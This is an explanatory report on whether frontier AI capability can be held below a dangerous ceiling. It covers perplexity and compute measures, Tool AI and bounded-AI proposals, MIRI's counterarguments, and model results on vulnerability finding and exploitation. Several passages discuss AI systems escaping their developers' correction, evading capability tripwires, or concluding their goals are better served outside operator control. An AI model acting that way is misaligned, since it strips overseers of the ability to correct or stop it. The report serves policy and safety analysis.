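# Whether AI capability can be held below a dangerous ceiling

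## What a capability ceiling is and what it would have to do

A capability ceiling is a level of artificial intelligence (AI) ability that developers do not exceed, either by choice or because a government or treaty compels them. The case for one is that if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, developers could stop short of that level and people could keep using less capable AI. The debate concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability yet reached, and possible future superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

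Choosing the level of a ceiling is hard because usefulness and danger tend to grow together. The news site heise, in *AI Safety Report 2026*, drew that point from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on which more than 100 independent experts advised. The same experts describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is especially sharp for a ceiling, which has to be in place before the danger it guards against appears.

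### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that predict what comes next in a text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a simplified account of how developers make one. They build a large computer, use it to train a model on a huge, unsorted body of data, and then apply other techniques to draw out the abilities the model has acquired.

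Pretraining is the long first stage. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and it then shifts the weights slightly so that the right token would have been more probable. Developers track progress by log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, on text that they have kept out of the training data:

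L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token in position i. A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki does not expect any model to reach zero, since some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

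Post-training turns this predictor into something that follows instructions, reasons and acts. Developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Running the finished model is called inference. It also uses computation, and much more of it when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

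Capability has several sources. More training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), allows a larger model and more data. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given amount of computation. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If methods have become twice as efficient since the base year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵. Elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training, adds ability without new pretraining.

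That last source has mattered a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, two OpenAI models released almost three years apart, in the scores that Pachocki released. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between those models and the published scores may not correct for this. But Pachocki makes the same general point, that reasoning raises capability drastically without changing perplexity. Pretraining has also been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, but a developer that stopped pretraining larger models could still release more capable ones the next year.

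As of December 2026, the strongest models work for hours on a single task and direct teams of AI subagents. Pachocki reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity and groundbreaking results in mathematics, including answers to questions his colleagues had long thought about. The models' performance is still uneven. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed one tester's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest release, in which the model managed its subagents well for two hours on a video game level, then stopped to ask an unanswerable question about file names.

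### The three conditions

Let C stand for the ceiling, U for the lowest level of capability that is useful enough to be worth stopping at, and D for the level at which danger begins. A ceiling does its job only if:

- U ≤ C, so that what remains permitted is useful;
- C < D, so that what remains permitted is not dangerous;
- both inequalities go on holding, year after year, while technology and society change around them.

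A capability ceiling can work only if the level at which a model becomes useful is below the level at which it becomes dangerous. Whether it is remains an open question, partly because capability is not a single quantity. A model may write software like an expert but plan a laboratory experiment badly, so the useful level depends on what people want the model for, and the dangerous level depends on what they fear from it.

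Developers already treat dangers separately. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. If each danger arises at its own level of capability, D, a general ceiling has to be below the lowest D.

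Misuse and loss of control illustrate why the levels differ. Misuse becomes a serious danger once a model gives a malicious person help they could not easily get elsewhere, and even a perfectly obedient model can do that. Loss of control requires a model that pursues something its developers did not intend and can escape their correction, which can happen even if no user means harm. The two dangers need not begin at similar levels of capability, or in the same order in every field.

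No one knows D beforehand either. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. He expects the next improvements in pretraining to bring further transformative abilities but says he does not know what they will be. A cautious regulator would therefore set C some margin below the best estimate of D. A wider margin gives up more usefulness, and with enough uncertainty the margin could cover the whole gap between U and D.

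D also changes, rising as society's defences improve and falling as they decay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives societal resilience a critical role in managing harm. A summary of the report by IISD, a policy institute, lists stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats. A model that can do little against well-maintained hospital networks might cripple neglected ones. A ceiling that was safe when legislators set it can therefore become unsafe if defences decay, even if no developer has trained a new model.

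A ceiling would also have to hold over time and across developers. Better prompts and tools can push a model past a ceiling it was below when its developer tested it. And one developer's restraint does not bind the others, so a ceiling that covers only careful companies leaves others to build the world's most capable models.

### Four kinds of limit

People who call for "limits" on AI often mean different things, and an argument against one kind of limit may not apply to another.

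Some people who fear extinction from AI do not want a permanent ceiling, one that is never lifted, though critics sometimes suppose that they all do. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces a reply in which Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long known for warning of that danger, says that people who think he and his allies want humanity never to build human-level AI have not been paying attention. He accepts that the world could be too cautious, but considers too little caution far more likely.

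A conditional ceiling can rise once developers show that stated safeguards work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described limits of this type in a post reprinted in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These limits would loosen as confidence in safety measures increases and as people's own capabilities grow. The condition has to be possible to meet, since otherwise the ceiling is permanent in practice, but the ceiling has little effect if any company can meet the condition with a few pages of paperwork.

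Limiting how fast AI improves does not cap how capable it can become. If the best model has capability K and can improve by at most r a year, it could reach a fixed danger level D in (D − K)/r years at the earliest. Halving r doubles that time, but slowing down prevents harm only if people use the time to raise D. Altman and Pachocki made a similar argument in June 2026 when they proposed an international body able to slow frontier development "so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) Fortune (2026) reported that a month later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Signatories included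 Pachocki and Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The statement does not specify a capability level at which to stop.

A limit on use leaves the ability in the model and restricts what the model may do with it. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released a model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, leaving the ability in place and adding safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), this was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level of capability.

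The line between limits on use and true ceilings is not sharp. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) defines capability control as hard limits on what a system is allowed to do in any context, including when a user tries to trick it. Developers can impose such limits by filtering the training data, altering the weights, or placing filters around the finished system. The paper distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it. A model that has learned to refuse questions about enhancing a pathogen usually still holds the knowledge, and a skilled attacker may extract it. Filtering the data, or "unlearning" the material afterwards, is meant to remove the knowledge, which would amount to a real ceiling in that one field. Neither method is fully reliable, since several research groups have found traces of supposedly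 unlearned knowledge that later re-emerged, and a model may work out harmful facts from harmless ones. Limits on use are weakest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because the developer no longer controls the system that runs them.

### From stunting to shared limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described two groups of methods that people could use to keep a machine more intelligent than themselves from acting against their interests: motivation selection, which gives the machine goals that suit people, and capability control, which restricts what it can do. One form of capability control is "stunting", in which the makers run the AI on slow hardware, cut its memory or restrict its data, as John Danaher explained in a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

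Bostrom saw a dilemma in this. If an AI's makers stunt it too much, it is just another piece of dumb software, but if they stunt it too little, it may overcome its handicaps. In the notation above, the makers have to find a C between U and D without knowing either. Restricting the AI's data does not obviously help. An AI given only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about the rest of the world, because a narrow dataset can have implications its compilers never noticed.

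Bostrom also discussed "ability tripwires", a precursor to the capability thresholds in today's company policies. Developers would test an AI regularly and shut it down if it showed new abilities, improved suspiciously fast or came near a set threshold. He thought these were useful during development, but that an advanced AI might evade them and developers might lose patience if the tripwires kept interrupting their work.

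*Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, likens capability control to slowing down research. It treats both as ways to gain time, because a controlled AI will fall behind as soon as someone less careful builds an uncontrolled one. The guide allows that this may be too gloomy, since a limited AI could still help people reach a more stable situation. A ceiling in the sense used here has to cover every project that could reach the frontier, not just a single project, as Bostrom's stunting did.

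Early in 2023 OpenAI said it did not believe it was "possible or desirable" for society to stop the development of artificial general intelligence forever. That May, its co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls each year, the number of builders is growing quickly, and the field is already heading toward it. They wrote that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

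These reasons explain why a ceiling would be hard to hold, but not whether a safe and useful level exists. The three founders still suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap yearly growth in capability, and that an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing resources. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Projects above it might also face restrictions on release, but there would be no general order to stop.

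OpenAI's position shifted during 2026. In September it committed to advocating international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". In November Pachocki called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They now say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Their proposed ceiling is conditional, so it does not contradict their refusal in 2023 to stop forever, but they are now asking rival developers to halt together at a shared level, which in 2023 they thought very difficult. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should lie or when it should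 take effect, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted.

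## Whether any level of AI is both useful enough and safe

People who believe that some level of AI is both useful enough and safe usually argue that danger comes from a combination of abilities, so developers could make AI safe by leaving one out. People who deny it usually pick a task they want AI to perform and conclude that any AI able to perform it would be dangerous. They disagree largely because they want AI to be useful for different things.

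### Leaving out one of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in AI that combines high levels of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote, in March 2025, only humans combined all three at a high level. He therefore reads AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as "autonomous general intelligence". He wants governments to prevent the development of AI that matches or exceeds top human experts on all three properties, partly by capping the computation developers may use. Companies could still build everything short of that.

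In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives in Keep the Future Human, Aguirre would still permit many AI systems that have only one or two of the three properties of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He considers systems with one property the least troublesome. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is highly capable at a single game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, such as a general and highly intelligent "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action itself. He calls the whole permitted range "Tool AI" and compares it to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but is not dangerous in the way a pet tiger is.

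Aguirre adds the condition that people must make the important decisions, and that wherever a tool acts by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. The guarantee must include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematical proofs can eventually provide such guarantees, for instance by showing that a person can always shut a program down. In 2025, programmers could prove only simple properties of short programs.

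Of the three properties, autonomy is the easiest to leave out but also the easiest to put back. Aguirre gave 90% odds that human-level agency would come from combining existing models with known techniques, because a software wrapper can turn a language model into an agent. Anyone who holds the weights of a passive oracle that is general and very intelligent can therefore write the software that completes the forbidden combination. Leaving out generality or intelligence is harder to undo, since restoring either takes new training. Developers have already given up on leaving out autonomy, as the long-running agents of 2026 show.

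### Bounded AI and uneven abilities

Proponents of "bounded AI" extend the idea from three properties to many. They treat every ability as a separate dimension, so each AI system is a point in a space with many dimensions. The "Goldilocks zone" is the region of that space where systems could deliver a large share of what people hope to get from superintelligence but couldn't do unlimited damage that nobody could interrupt. Proponents conjecture that people can safely get the main benefits of superintelligence from systems that stay in this zone.

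A system in that zone would be strong in some abilities and deliberately weak in others. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, already fits this description. Biologists rely on it, though it cannot do anything else. A model for drug research would not need knowledge of politics or the ability to persuade people. If the conjecture is right, regulators could limit a few abilities and let the others rise, rather than setting a single ceiling for all of them.

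The same proponents admit that in many fields the useful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones. Their examples include medical research, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems, which make up a good part of what people most want from AI. They would also not use bounded AI to automate alignment research as a whole, because people understand that field too poorly to set the bounds. Much of their evidence that AI can have some abilities without others comes from early-2025 models, which could answer doctoral-level questions but still fail at noughts and crosses. They do not claim that this natural unevenness will last.

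Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched how a regulator might apply the idea. An international project would have a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a set amount of computation and are meant to produce especially dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research. Companies could still train equally large models for other purposes, and governments would subsidise AI for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements between rivals. Forethought acknowledges that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. This is a serious weakness, because fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training. A rule based on developers' aims also doesn't address abilities that appear unintentionally.

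### What existing models could still do

Aguirre also argues that stopping would mean giving up less than people think. He wrote that users had explored only a little of what existing AI could do, and that several of the most capable systems, such as those for scientific prediction, are narrow and need comparatively little computation. Medicine already has millions of able researchers, so he would give them better tools and see how much they achieve. He expects the permitted systems to cause problems, including scams, lost jobs and personalised manipulation, but judges that systems comparable to the best of early 2025 are "probably manageable" if people make the effort.

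He concedes that cures would come later and that this is a real drawback. But he argues that humanity can still build AGI later, once someone has shown how to do it safely, whereas it cannot undo a disaster. This is a good reason to wait if waiting produces that knowledge. It offers little to people who will die before the cures arrive, and anyone who thinks disaster is very unlikely will find the delay harder to justify.

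The unused benefits of today's AI make it easier to show that a ceiling at today's level would leave people with something useful, but they don't affect whether that level is safe. They count only if "useful" means useful to doctors, programmers and other ordinary users. The first step in the strongest argument against a safe and useful level is to reject that definition.

### The argument that helpful AI is already dangerous

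In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that some developer will eventually build a superintelligence nobody can control unless something prevents it. The piece is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In MIRI's view, a weaker AI solves the problem only if it helps prevent that outcome, and any AI able to do so needs powerful, general abilities that its makers cannot confine to the intended task. MIRI concludes that such an AI would already need to be aligned, and that nobody has a method for aligning it.

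Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* claims that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do and that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The evidence is that people had looked for such an act and hadn't found one. This deserves some weight because they badly wanted to succeed, but there were few of them and they were looking for a single decisive act.

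MIRI's main example came from senior figures in AI, who suggested years ago that a powerful AI might simply persuade the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. It would only have to talk, so it would need no robots or laboratory. MIRI replies that if honest argument is enough, people can make the argument today, and it reports that officials in Washington have been more receptive than it expected. If honest argument is not enough, the AI must be able to change the minds of leaders, few of whom would agree to meet a machine known for convincing anyone of anything. It would have to predict in detail how people react and steer them towards an outcome they resist, and it could use the same ability on its own operators.

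The dilemma works against a superhuman persuader, but it doesn't cover more modest help, such as an AI that gathers evidence, drafts treaty language or looks for terms that two rival governments could both accept. Such help would make honest argument easier and better without overpowering anyone. MIRI could fairly answer that this kind of work will not stop a determined developer by itself. Governments would then have to stop the developer themselves, so the AI would not need to be strong enough to do it for them.

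MIRI comes close to granting this when it discusses another proposal, an AI that only writes mathematical proofs for a trusted program to check. It asks which theorem would prevent the next developer from building something lethal. "This AI is safe" is not a usable theorem, because nobody knows how to state it mathematically. Some people have answered that a worldwide regime could forbid every AI except provers. MIRI accepts that this might work, but points out that the prover would then add nothing to the safety the regime provides.

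This criticism of the prover is correct, but the concession matters more for the question of a ceiling, because a ceiling held by international agreement is a regime of that kind. Under such an agreement, the permitted AI only has to be worth having and does not have to secure the world. People find AI worth having at a far lower level of capability than it would need to stop every rival project. MIRI's argument therefore counts against the proposal it was written to answer, in which a company keeps raising capability while promising to use the results gently, but not against a ceiling that governments can enforce. The difficulty would return if enforcement itself needed very capable AI, for instance to design new verification technology. MIRI warns that people could not reliably tell whether an AI's blueprints for radically new technology were safe to use.

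### Whether general skill can be confined

MIRI's claim about confinement also applies under an enforced ceiling, because a permitted AI might still have dangerous abilities that nobody wanted. MIRI says developers who train an AI to drive red cars very well should not be surprised when it also drives blue ones. It adds that an AI's value comes from its generality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, changed the economy very little, whereas ChatGPT led people to expect a great economic shift. If that is right, whatever makes a bounded AI safe also makes it less valuable.

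Chess programs and AlphaFold show that confinement works when the training is narrow, but the car example shows that it fails when two tasks rely on the same underlying skill. The overlap between useful and dangerous tasks therefore has to be assessed field by field, and may be large in software and small in protein structure.

Being able to escape control also doesn't mean an AI would be inclined to. MIRI asks how an AI could be superhumanly capable in the ways people want and still fail to notice that its goals would be better served outside its operators' control. The question assumes that the AI's goals conflict with its operators' goals. A developer with good evidence that its model was obedient could accept more capability before loss of control became the main worry. The risk of misuse doesn't depend on a conflict of goals, and it is also easier to measure. Researchers have measured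 it best in the search for software flaws.

### Software flaws, for repair and for attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its developers did not intend. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities by reading the code, guessing where a mistake might be and running the program to check. Their work differs only after they find one, when a defender writes a patch and an attacker builds an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of the vulnerability.

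In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure for finding vulnerabilities with the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the model in an isolated container with a program's source code and gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. One copy ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, other copies each examined one file, and a final copy discarded trivial findings.

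The procedure found a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer confirmed which range of data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not its start. An attacker could choose a start so far away that the arithmetic overflowed. The same number then passed as both below one limit and above another, which made the system write to a nonexistent address and crash. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings.

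Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to exploit vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and write that the same improvements help the model both patch and exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

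Every published fix puts people who have not yet installed it at risk, because it can serve as the starting point for an attack. ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model a faulty version of the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes it. The model has to work back from the patch to an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code for 21 of the 41 flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model could turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours, which had previously taken weeks.

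Finding flaws and exploiting them are still different skills, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July, reports tests of both skills, so they can be compared. In one test, models searched for flaws in 228 open-source projects with no hints about where to look. In the other, they tried to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, without some of its usual defences. Anthropic switched off the models' safeguards for both tests.

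| Model | Open-source targets on which it found a flaw | Open-source targets it fully hijacked | Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 22 (8.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 (52.4%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 221 (88.4%) |

Opus 5 offers some support to both sides of the argument. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, yet it produced about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, as one would expect from MIRI's example of the red and blue cars. But while Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many general tests and finds flaws about as often, it is clearly worse at exploiting them. General ability therefore does not determine every particular ability, as proponents of bounded AI say. The gap is still too small to make Opus 5 harmless, and the UK AI Security Institute judged the two models similarly capable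 of attacking small, weakly secured networks.

Anthropic has also tried to create such a gap on purpose. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but it is also less capable overall, so the comparison cannot show whether the experiment worked.

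### Where a safe level would lie

In cybersecurity, the best candidate for a model that is both useful and safe is Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Working with Mozilla, Anthropic used it to find 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have the model exploit what it had found. It succeeded twice, and only in a test environment that lacked the browser's main protective barrier. Anthropic concluded that the model favoured defenders because it was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

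It also predicted that the gap would not last long. By 7 April, Anthropic had repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. On ExploitGym, a larger test with 898 known vulnerabilities, Cheng and colleagues counted 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6. A useful and safe level may well have existed, but the most capable models passed it in about two months. To stop there, developers would have had to recognise that level at the time and hold back a model that was better at nearly everything else.

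Defenders arguably need stronger models too, and some have used them well. Anthropic reported in its first update on Glasswing that the security company Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both are large companies that employ people to do this. The results look different for open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers.

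Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the flaws its models have found in open-source code. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities counted before any human review. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, more than half of them without independent review. Maintainers had patched 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched" as having a fix in the project's own code, which users may not have installed.

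Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gave reasons to read such figures sceptically in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Around the start of September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but he could find only 202 marked as fixed in the detailed ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high-severity, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The number of serious flaws is therefore probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. Garrity still regards AI as very valuable for finding flaws. Comparing his figures with those for November shows that models added candidate flaws far faster than maintainers patched them, with nearly 12,000 added and 208 patched in about two months.

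Defenders can now find flaws faster than people can review them, and Anthropic itself names human review as the bottleneck. Until that changes, a model that finds more flaws adds little protection for volunteer projects, and one that exploits them better adds to the danger. This favours a low ceiling on cyber abilities, at least until flaws can be fixed as fast as they are found. The argument would weaken if stronger models could also take over the checking and patching. Anthropic has had some success with agents that write a patch, then test that the flaw is gone and that the program still works, but it does not claim that maintainers can accept every such patch without review.

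### If the safe level is already behind us

Today's models are well past both levels that observers thought acceptable. Aguirre's "probably manageable" described the best systems of early 2025, and Anthropic's view that defenders had the advantage was about Opus 4.6. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported stronger cyber abilities than in any model it had released before. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

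None of this proves that frontier models are already dangerous. "Low" still means low, and the public does not get these abilities in full. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. With these safeguards, the product may not yet have passed the safe level, but the bare model, which can produce a working exploit for someone with no security training, probably has for cyberattacks.

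With a ceiling at today's level, safety would then depend on the safeguards and on keeping the weights secret, so a single theft or careless release could undo it. Other developers could also still build models up to that level. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and a rule that only forbids going higher would not prevent that.

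A ceiling would give defenders one advantage. As long as models keep improving, each new one can find flaws in old code that the last one missed. If models stopped improving, the flaws they could find in old code would gradually run out, and developers could use the same models to check new code before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run for much the same reason, although they think attackers might gain at first. A ceiling that is unsafe when governments adopt it could therefore become safe later, though that might take a while. Even if Anthropic reported nothing new, maintainers working at the autumn's pace would need more than three years to clear the backlog of 4,458 unpatched flaws that it and its partners had reported.

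Governments could instead set the ceiling lower, at about the level of Opus 4.6. They would then have to make companies withdraw models that people already use for work, including those that defenders are using to find these flaws. They could not recall any model whose weights people had already downloaded.

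## How anyone would know where the ceiling lies

A government that wanted to hold AI at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 would need a way to measure that level, preferably one it could apply before a company trained anything stronger. The main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, tests of specific abilities, and log-perplexity, the average prediction error that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed as a shared measure in November 2026. Each has a serious weakness as the basis for a ceiling.

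| | Training compute | Tests of specific abilities | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers know it before training? | Yes, by calculation | No, they need a trained model | Roughly, by extrapolating from smaller runs |
| Does it track danger? | Poorly | Directly, but only for dangers that someone thought to test | Loosely, and it misses gains from post-training |
| Can outsiders compare developers? | Yes, with shared counting rules | Yes, if testers use the same tasks and equal effort | Only on the same text, with a correction for how each model splits it |
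| Can a developer game it? | By shifting computation to stages that the rule does not count | By testing half-heartedly | By making the model worse at predicting things that do not matter |

### Training compute

Developers can calculate a model's pretraining compute in advance. A common approximation is six FLOP per weight per token, so a model with 10¹² weights trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

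Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the chips averaged a third of that, the run took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is the only measure an inspector could estimate without seeing the model.

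Training compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used roughly a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, partly because researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure disclosed by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of those models, and any fixed cap allows more capable models each year as methods improve.

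### Pachocki's proposal

Log-perplexity is an attempt to measure what the computation produced. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from better pretraining, so developers should watch how well the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. The log-perplexity L is the average of −ln p over the test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L.

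OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to the Hindustan Times. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this text and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in steps. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year. Pachocki expects the next such jump at 0.68 to 0.7.

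Pachocki does not state the unit. If the scores are averages per token and use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.69 and 0.76 to a perplexity of 2.14. On that reading, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens. The next expected jump would come at a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The differences are small for such large changes in ability because the scores average over every token. Most tokens in a computer program are easy to predict, so a model that understands the program better improves mainly on the few hard ones.

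The scores have recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The second line covers less than a year of releases, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. But if the newer rate holds, developers who want to agree on a limit above 0.7 may have only months to do it.

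Pachocki would base the industry's common limits on "perplexity and other measurements" and tie each limit to a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring models. He prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because benchmarks stop being useful once models solve them. GPT-4 had largely solved the tests used for GPT-3, whereas perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can keep improving for much longer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They can also check it during the run and stop as it nears the limit, before there is a finished model to misuse or steal.

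### Where the score and ability come apart

Pachocki lists four weaknesses in his own proposal. The one critics press hardest is that log-perplexity ignores everything developers do after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity scores, yet METR estimates that GPT-5.2 can complete much longer software tasks, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, or 90 times as long.

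Kaplan made the same point by setting OpenAI's scores beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

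A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of this kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

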